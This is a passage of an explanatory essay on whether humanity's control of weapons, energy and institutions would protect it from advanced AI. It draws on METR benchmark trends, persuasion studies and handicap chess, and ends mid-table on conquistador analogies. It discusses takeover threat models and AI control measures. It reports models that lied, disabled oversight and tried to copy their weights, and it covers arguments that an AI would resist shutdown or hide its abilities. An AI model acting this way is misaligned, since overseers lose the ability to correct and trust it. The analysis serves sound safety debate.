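# Would humanity's military and intellectual advantage protect it against advanced AI?

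## The argument that humans hold decisive power over AI

Some AI researchers and company heads think that advanced AI could one day take power from humanity or kill everyone. A common reply is that humanity is too strong for that. People own the weapons, power stations and chip factories, make and enforce the laws, and still do some kinds of work better than any machine. On this view, an AI that turned on its makers would lose. Critics answer that humanity's lead is shrinking, and that its power would protect it only if people could use it in time.

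Some leaders of AI companies think advanced AI could be catastrophic. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really really badly" at 25 percent. In 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Lee takes the worry seriously but thinks it is mistaken, mostly for reasons concerning the balance of power between humans and AI.

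An AI model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text and other data, instead of writing its rules by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Companies train and run these models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun called agents "systems that can produce actions in the world" and complained that almost none of them can predict the results of their actions.

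An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, which can happen without malice or consciousness. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, also in Understanding AI, Lee compares misalignment to hiring someone who then pursues their own goals at the employer's expense.

### The argument in premises

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. Step by step, it goes like this:

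1. Humans control the weapons, the energy supply, the chip factories and the institutions on which AI systems depend.
2. AI systems are weaker than humanity overall, in skill as well as in material.
3. A side with that much control and strength can stop the other side.
4. So AI cannot overpower humanity now.
5. People will notice any threat to their lead and will preserve it.
6. So AI will never be able to overpower humanity.

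If steps 1 to 3 are true, step 4 follows. Step 6 does not follow from them alone, because steps 1 and 2 describe a single point in time and AI test scores keep rising. Someone can accept steps 1 to 4 and still expect humanity to lose its position within ten years. Reaching step 6 also requires step 5, which is a forecast about how governments and companies will behave.

Lee gave a reason to believe part of this argument in the comments under another essay in Understanding AI. Suppose an AI had a trillion dollars and the labour of a million workers, and set out to build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would first need a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.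 Scattered secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavier equipment a global war would require.

This is a good argument against an AI that builds an army from nothing, but it is much weaker if people hand over an existing one. Someone, apparently Lee, concedes this in a reply in the same thread, writing that people should keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure but may lack the foresight and discipline to do it, so step 5 looks more like advice than a prediction.

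People would also have to notice the danger early enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates this with an asteroid in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say how long it would take to build.

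### Power possessed and power usable

Step 3 has a second gap, because a side may have power that it cannot use. Its usable power is the part it can apply in time, to the right target, and with losses it will accept. To use its power effectively against a hostile AI system, a government that can bomb any data centre on Earth must still find out which ones are running the system, act before it copies itself elsewhere, and accept the loss of any hospitals and banks that run on the same machines.

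A reader in the Understanding AI thread offered a more everyday example. Workers in an Amazon warehouse take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs, so a rogue AI in that software could ship goods wherever it liked without the staff noticing. Amazon would still own the building and employ everyone in it. The author replied that he had trouble seeing how an AI could get from there to taking over the world. That is a fair objection, but the reader was right that a company can own something without directing it.

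Russell says the reply he hears most often from AI researchers is that people can just switch the machine off. Alan Turing also considered this, but had little faith in it. Russell answers that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would already have thought of the switch and taken steps against it. It wouldn't need a will to live to do this, because it couldn't achieve its objective, whatever that was, while switched off. He compares relying on the switch to trying to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

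Russell's answer is relevant to step 6 but barely to step 4, because it assumes a machine that already plans better than its opponents. He also doesn't explain what steps the machine would take. It would presumably need copies of itself on other computers, money or human helpers, and a defender of the argument can ask how it would get those without anyone noticing.

### What the advantage might protect against

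"Overpower" covers outcomes that differ a good deal, and human strength does not help equally with all of them.

Defeating humanity in open conflict would be easier than causing its extinction, since the losers may live on under terms the winner sets. Chimpanzees are roughly in that position, and as Russell puts it, they survive only because humans deign to allow it. Armies, bunkers and control of the power grid matter for both outcomes, but a weapon such as an engineered virus might kill people who would have won a war.

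Humans can lose control of particular AI systems while remaining far stronger than them. For example, an agent could escape its restrictions and do damage for a weekend without overpowering anyone. Nuclear weapons do nothing to prevent such an escape, though human power determines how far the damage spreads. Lee would prevent it by giving each copy of an agent its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with only the files it needs. He found the alternative of approving each action by hand hopeless in practice. When he tested the coding agent Claude Code, he often did not understand its requests, got annoyed, and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. One reader objected that a sandbox works only against an agent that cannot hack its way out.

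People could also hand decisions over to AI gradually, without a fight. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several others, warned in a 2024 paper that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on human checking of AI decisions or lose to competitors who did. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises a related worry from Jan Kulveit and coauthors, that states and economies have served people partly because they needed people's labour and thought, and that automation ends this need. Military superiority is little use here, because there is no attack to repel and the people who would have to order the use of force may be content with how things are going.

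Lee doubts that competition will force anyone to give up human review of AI. Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers already accept slow reviews because a serious mistake would hurt them more than the delay. A factory takes months or years to build however fast an AI draws the blueprint, so spending a month checking the blueprint matters little. That seems right about factories, but it is less reassuring about cyber defence or air combat, where the side that waits for human approval may be defeated before it can act.

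### Why some expect people to stay on top

LeCun, Lee and the economist Robin Hanson all doubt that AI will overpower humanity, but only Lee's case rests mainly on the balance of power.

LeCun argues that humans will keep power over AI because they set its goals. He told TIME in January 2024 that AI systems would be "subservient to us" however smart they became. He said the urge to dominate comes from evolution in social species, not from intelligence, and that orangutans lack it because they are not social. In his view, building that urge into a machine would be stupid, and nobody would buy the result. The Decoder reports that he expects AI to surpass humans in every domain while humans remain the "apex species". In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he said "we will still be their boss", comparing future AI to a staff of research assistants, some of them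 better scientists than their employer.

LeCun therefore concedes the intellectual half of step 2 in the long run, but he does not think he needs it. When TIME's interviewer asked about a person who deliberately builds an AI that seeks power, LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with the good ones acting as police. This argument does rely on strength, but the strength belongs to other AI systems, and it protects people only if those systems are on their side. His complaint at Brown also weakens his position, because a system that cannot foresee the results of its actions can do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody set with the best intentions.

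Hanson would rely on shared law rather than on the robots' goals to protect humans. In a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares the situation to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need low prices, good company and neighbours who respect property. Their neighbours' other values hardly matter. He argues that humans among vastly more capable robots would be in the same position, and could live comfortably on what they own, provided that the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves.

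In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues by analogy that robots wouldn't just take humans' property. Short people could in theory rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones, but blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Short people also have tall friends. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts and treaties have long kept the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

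Of the three men, Hanson has thought most about a humanity that has already lost its lead. The protection he describes depends on AI systems being numerous, having reason to fear one another, and living mixed in with human society, since he grants that violence is more common between groups that live apart. The AI systems must also be unable or unwilling to agree on a law that protects only themselves. This last condition is the doubtful one, because AI systems might easily tell themselves from humans, whereas blond people, for example, cannot easily tell whether they are next to be attacked.

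Lee argues that humans would have more resources than a rogue AI. He points out in Understanding AI that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman kept that power because enriching uranium and intercepting Nazi messages took the resources of a state. A rogue AI would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. Lee thinks chess is a misleading comparison because both players start with equal armies and see the whole board. He adds that the best AI would have to outwit humans advised by the second-best AI.

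The physicists are a weaker example than they seem, because Fermi and Szilard wanted the Allies to win. Their careers are little evidence of what a brilliant scientist with other goals could have done from inside the Manhattan Project. The point about the second-best AI is stronger, but it holds only if that AI gives honest advice. Lee expects developers to remain able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals. If they can't, the AI giving advice may have the same flaw as the AI humans are trying to defeat.

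### Why others expect the advantage to fail

Russell argues from what happened to other species. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people do, and it has not helped them. In *Human Compatible*, the book from which his article comes, he calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas' future now depends on what a more intelligent species decides, even though gorillas are stronger than people. The analogy is a fair warning against relying on physical strength, but humans never depended on gorillas for electricity, as AI depends on humans. Humans also had large brains for a very long time before they had much power over other animals, because they first had to accumulate tools and knowledge.

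Russell argues, against LeCun, that nobody needs to build in a drive for survival or resources. He says such drives arise as subgoals of almost any objective, since a machine that has been shut down cannot achieve anything. A December 2024 study by the testing organisation Apollo Research, which Lee discusses, provides some evidence for this. Apollo gave models one goal in their standing instructions and a conflicting one in the user's request. Some of the models lied, tried to disable their overseers' controls, or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Lee accepts the result but stresses how artificial the situation was. The study counts against the idea that such behaviour appears only where someone designs it in, but it does not show how often the behaviour would appear in ordinary use or whether it would succeed.

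The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the groundwork in *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis, which Russell quotes, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kinder. Bostrom and others have also argued that more resources help with nearly any open-ended goal. Together these ideas explain how a conflict could start without anyone wanting one, but they do not establish who would win.

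Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares think humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter on that fight titled "We'd Lose". In their online notes, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to counter, contain or keep up with such a machine "a dicey affair". They expect it to make up for its lack of factories by inventing better ones. They describe a tree as a self-replicating factory that turns air into wood, and say a mind that completely understood biochemistry could design other such factories for its own purposes. Their "best wild guess" is that it would crack the secrets of DNA in less than a week.

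The two sides disagree about how far thought can replace experiment. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI models without understanding them, and that evolution is so intricate that no one, however clever, could predict its results. Lee turns this argument against them by asking why living cells would be any easier to predict. Lee argues that a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time, equipment and money. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and so assume from the start that whatever understands the world can also act on it. The need for experiments is a good objection to the idea that an AI could win in a week, but a weaker one if the AI takes ten years and has paying customers who run its experiments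 for it.

Contests between unequal sides, and tests, exercises and formal models of such contests, provide evidence about how much a superior position is worth, which more argument of this kind will not settle. For each, the questions are what advantage the stronger side had, whether it could use that advantage, and how long the advantage lasted.

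## Measured progress: how fast the intellectual lead is shrinking

The argument from human strength assumes that AI systems are weaker than humanity in both skill and material. Skill is easier to test, because researchers can give a person and a machine the same task. The best-known attempt comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its results suggest that people are quickly losing their lead in software work that a computer can check, but are keeping more of it where quality is a matter of judgment.

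### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

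METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, and estimates the length when it has no reliable times.

Each model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. In its simplest form the curve is

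P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

A model with a 50 percent chance of success on two-hour tasks might complete half of them every time, or each of them half the time. METR found a mixture of the two when it tested GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

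### From four minutes to a working week

The horizon has grown enormously in three and a half years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's values from early 2023 to February 2026. *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) gives the next value, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest, citing the news site The Information on METR's update of November 2026.

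| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | at least 16 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

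The later values are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. To locate the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

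METR responded by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results on 20 November. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but those times are estimates. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is therefore approximate.

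Some critics think the whole series is unsound. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks are unlike real software work. METR concedes much of the second point. It says its testers lacked an employee's background in each task, so they probably took longer, and a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of a new hire's work. These faults affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If METR overstated every human time by the same factor, the horizon would still have grown from minutes to days.

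### How quickly the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, after revising its tasks, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the November update. The estimates differ partly because they start in different years, and the one that starts in 2019 includes a period of slower growth.

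Small differences in doubling time compound. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours, or one working week, in September 2026. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, by September 2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 430 hours by then, or roughly two and a half months of work. It would pass 2,000 hours, a full working year, around May 2028 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one.

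The starting point matters less. If the true figure for September 2026 were 20 hours, every date would move back by only one doubling time, or four to seven months.

Neither line is a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business that extends METR's trend in a similar way, states that its dates hold only if the fitted trend continues. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that it would not. The post estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The November update shows no slowdown yet.

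AI could also speed up its own development. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on how long investors keep paying for it.

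### Where people still lead

People are still much more reliable than the 50 percent horizons suggest. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was just 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50 percent success does not measure reliability at all.

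How much this protects people depends on what happens when the AI fails. An AI that needs five independent steps to go right, each with a 50 percent chance, will succeed about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent a step, it will succeed about a third of the time. But if nobody notices its failures, it can try again, at least on tasks it sometimes gets right. The human lead in reliability may not last long either. METR finds very similar trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons. If Opus 4.5's gap between the two is typical, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50 percent horizon on the fast trend, and about two years after on the slow one.

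Records of everyday work inside AI companies show weaker performance by the models than METR's tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covered tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents over the previous six months. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's November 2026 report under the same title estimated that agents' rate of success without help on tasks of that length rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. On tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23 to 46 percent. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may be due to changes in which tasks its researchers delegate.

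In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart are more than 30 times longer. Naam says that an expert who knows a project works much faster than METR's newcomers, which would explain a gap of up to ten times but not one this large.

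Naam is probably right that the horizons overstate what an agent can do unaided in an office, but his comparison is rough. He adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and researchers don't pick the tasks they delegate at random. His evidence also does not show that agents have stopped improving, since their unaided success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

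The clearest human lead is in open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and an author may be too attached to their own approach to judge a different one fairly. But the agents had ample time and money, so they seem to have struggled to decide what was worth trying.

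METR reported similar findings in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies improve models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer than when it takes months to learn whether a research direction was good.

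People also get more than AI does from large budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison METR based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human contributors put in about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. The best of them achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while two older models achieved nothing. METR estimated that AI was the better value only below a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

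It is harder to say how long people will remain the main source of ideas. The OpenAI researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. Two months later, they described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

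An AI would need to do a great deal of physical work to build weapons or repair power lines without people, and METR's tests have little bearing on such work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving cars and to operating a computer, using data that METR considered less robust. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A week-long horizon in software is therefore poor evidence about whether a robot could run a factory.

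### Narayanan and Kapoor on human ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparing AI with an unaided person. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, which people can and should keep under control. They do not expect it to become a separate species that overtakes humanity.

In their view, human ability has always grown with people's knowledge and tools rather than being fixed by biology, and AI is one of those tools. A better model therefore makes the people who use it more capable, and a hostile AI should be compared with humans who have AI of their own.

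Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A model gains power only as people build products around it, adopt them and give them authority, which they expect to take decades in most of the economy. Organisations can limit that authority through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

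Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limits of speed and memory matter so much that programs play far better than any person. In many tasks, they think, chance limits performance, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

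The argument about tools and Lee's argument about the second-best AI both hold only where people can trust their AI and have time to use it. Adoption can also be fast where it matters most. Hospitals may well take decades to hand over important work to AI, but AI companies are already doing so. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September.

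### Persuasion and forecasting put to the test

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive, and they were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

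In a follow-up, experts practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments. They still lost. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, the experts could tie with it. The AI seems to have won mainly by producing more information, faster.

This badly weakens the idea that trained people are near the limit in persuasion. Speed was the decisive human weakness, much as it is in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction is not refuted, because changing someone's mind about a policy does not make them act against their interests. Even someone who donates money may be glad to have given it. Their point about tools is not refuted either, since a canvasser with an AI drafting the messages might do as well as the AI alone, though the canvasser would then contribute little beyond a name and a face.

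Their prediction about forecasting had more support when researchers compared AI with human forecasters in 2025. On ForecastBench, a running contest organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language models still trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. But the gap was shrinking, and the institute extrapolated that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. That would still fit the prediction, which allows AI to match trained people and would be refuted only by a clear and lasting lead over teams of them.

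### Why a test score is not a measure of power

By late 2026, AI had matched or passed skilled people at many self-contained programming tasks and at written persuasion. People were still more reliable on long tasks and better at choosing research questions and judging whether the work was good. Even if AI is weaker overall, that is a poor basis for guaranteeing that people will always be safe from it, because AI has caught up on some tasks that would help it in a conflict, such as cybersecurity.

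Even a very high score would not show that an AI could overpower anyone. METR supplies the computer, tools and budget, and gives each task a clear, fixed goal. Witkin, quoting METR's own list of limitations, points out that none of the tasks involve competing or cooperating with other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. An AI acting against people would have to find its own resources while its opponents changed passwords and cut off accounts, and one mistake could give it away.

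Scores can also understate what AI can do. METR measures what one agent achieves in one attempt, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a model might hide its abilities. A time horizon of one working week roughly indicates what a single agent can do with a computer, a budget and no one opposing it.

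## Handicap chess and the conquest of Mexico: when skill beats a larger force

People on both sides of the debate use two analogies to judge whether skill can defeat a larger force. One is handicap chess, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. The other is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. About 500 invaders began it in 1519 and finished it two years later with a great deal of local help.

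### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A gap of 400 points therefore makes the stronger player a ten-to-one favourite. Masters are rated about 2200, and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated in the 2800s.

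The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. titotal was rated about 1100 and had roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an equal game, so titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, each side won two games, though four games are too few to draw a firm conclusion. With only a rook missing, titotal needed about 20 games to draw and another 30 to win, a win rate of about 2 percent. With a knight missing, titotal lost every game.

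By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set is worth 39 points. An opponent without a queen has 30. titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity, because equal exchanges make a lead proportionally larger. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the count is 27 to 18, and the side with 18 has few pieces left to set traps with.

An extra rook helped titotal far less than two extra bishops did, though it is worth only one point less. A rook starts in a corner and usually joins the game late. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the extra rook could move freely, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. In the wider argument, the rook is an example of power that titotal had but could not use in time.

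titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details of a fight that the amateur was bound to lose. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can win, and that some material lead will defeat any level of skill. A weaker AI that people control might then beat a cleverer one that they don't, if it had enough resources.

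A material lead is worth less to a player who cannot exploit it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level, perhaps 600 to an 1800-rated student, and around 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he played without his queen.

### Leela, which trained for the handicap

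Stockfish was a poor test of how well a machine can play with fewer pieces, because it assumes its opponent will find the best reply. Suppose it is a queen down and must choose between two moves. The first loses slowly to any sensible opponent. The second loses at once to one correct reply, which half of amateurs would miss. The second is much better against an amateur, but Stockfish is built to choose the first.

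The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have made versions for handicap games. A commenter on the forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recalls, with some uncertainty, that these versions trained against neural networks that imitate human players. The commenter also says Leela used to play worse if it calculated for too long, because it would find how to refute its own best ideas.

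Leela plays much better than Stockfish when starting without a queen. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a person now needs a rating of about 2400, nearly International Master strength, to break even with it in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. The same source estimates that strong players perform about 600 points better against Leela in slow games, at least when it is missing a rook. If slow play helped equally at queen odds, a person would still need a rating of about 1800 to break even, whereas titotal, rated 1100, won nine games in ten against Stockfish. This comparison is rough, but the difference is too large to be explained by the time limits.

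The Jerusalem tournament, on 29 November 2025, was a stricter test than casual online games. Nineteen strong players competed for prize money, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela ran on two home computers, replied at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one of them. In 31 of the 38 games it started without a rook, against players rated from 1900 to 2463. It won 18 of those games, drew 8 and lost 5. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, that score corresponds to a rating of 2321.

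Most of the people who faced Leela at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their official ratings. Partly for this reason, the tournament report puts the break-even point higher, at about 2400. Humans won by simplifying the position, as titotal had, but they had to play nearly perfectly. Every winner scored at least 97 percent on an accuracy scale that compares each move with Stockfish's choices, while some people lost with over 90 percent.

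| Missing piece | Usual value | Estimated value at the start of a game | titotal's result against Stockfish 14 | Rating needed to break even with Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 | Lost every game | About 2600 in slow games |
| Rook | 5 | 4 | Won about 2 percent | About 2400 in slow games |
| Two bishops | 6 | 3.5 for one bishop | Won 2 of 4 | No estimate |
| Queen | 9 | 8 | Won 9 of 10 | Nearly 2400 in blitz |

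The estimates of starting value and break-even rating come from Leela Chess Zero, which counts one particular pawn as 1. They help explain titotal's trouble with the rook. The usual piece values describe the end of a game, when a rook has open lines to move along, but at the start an extra rook is worth little more than an extra knight.

Time to think is also a large part of the human advantage. In blitz games at rook odds, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. Speed gave AI a similar edge in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. In a conflict with an AI, people might not be able to choose how much time they have to think.

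By December 2025, Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts some of these by handicap, time limit and the human player's rating, and finds that Leela can be beaten but overcomes its disadvantage more often than not. The sample is biased in Leela's favour. People who win consistently tend to stop or choose a harder setting, while those who lose often keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual, and since the games do not affect their ratings, they may resign too soon. Some rating groups contain few games, and at one handicap a single person who played more than a thousand games distorted the result for players rated 1400 to 1499. The author guesses that the resulting estimates of Leela's strength are a couple of hundred points too high.

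One commenter, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat even the specially trained Leela after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. titotal was therefore right that a large enough lead can overcome greater skill, but the games against Stockfish made the necessary lead look much smaller than it is. An AI that loses to people in a test might do much better after practising against them from a position of weakness.

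A rogue AI might not get that practice. Leela could lose any number of training games without consequence, whereas an AI caught plotting against its developers would probably end up worse off. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a passage on AI control that makes this point and adds that researchers who play the attacker can fail, learn and try again. But developers already train models to get around obstacles in software, and some of that skill might transfer.

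### What chess leaves out

Lee objected that the chess comparison gives both sides equal armies. A handicap fixes that, but both players still see the whole board, follow fixed rules and know when the game has started. titotal acknowledges that real conflict involves secrets, new technology, betrayal and many more strategies, all of which favour the cleverer side. But humanity's material lead could also be far greater than an extra queen, particularly if people discover a rogue AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers.

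One reader objected that finding the AI early is also a contest of wits, and that a superintelligence would not reveal itself until it had won. The objection assumes that the AI becomes good at hiding before it does anything worth noticing. A less capable AI might try to win too soon and be easy to catch, and people could then learn from its attempt.

People's remaining strengths might not save them either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes blocked positions that a beginner can recognise as draws but Stockfish evaluates as clear wins. Stockfish still beats every human, because such positions are rare and its opponents cannot steer every game towards one. Similarly, people's better judgment about which research questions to pursue would help in a conflict only if the outcome depended on that judgment.

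Chess also has no recruiting. In a war, people may change sides because they resent their ruler or expect the other side to win. In Mexico, the invaders recruited most of the winning army after they arrived.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a small force can quickly take over a large region with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. He was responding to people who thought an AI starting in one laboratory would need almost godlike powers to take over the world, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

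| Commander | Invading force | Opponent | Outcome |
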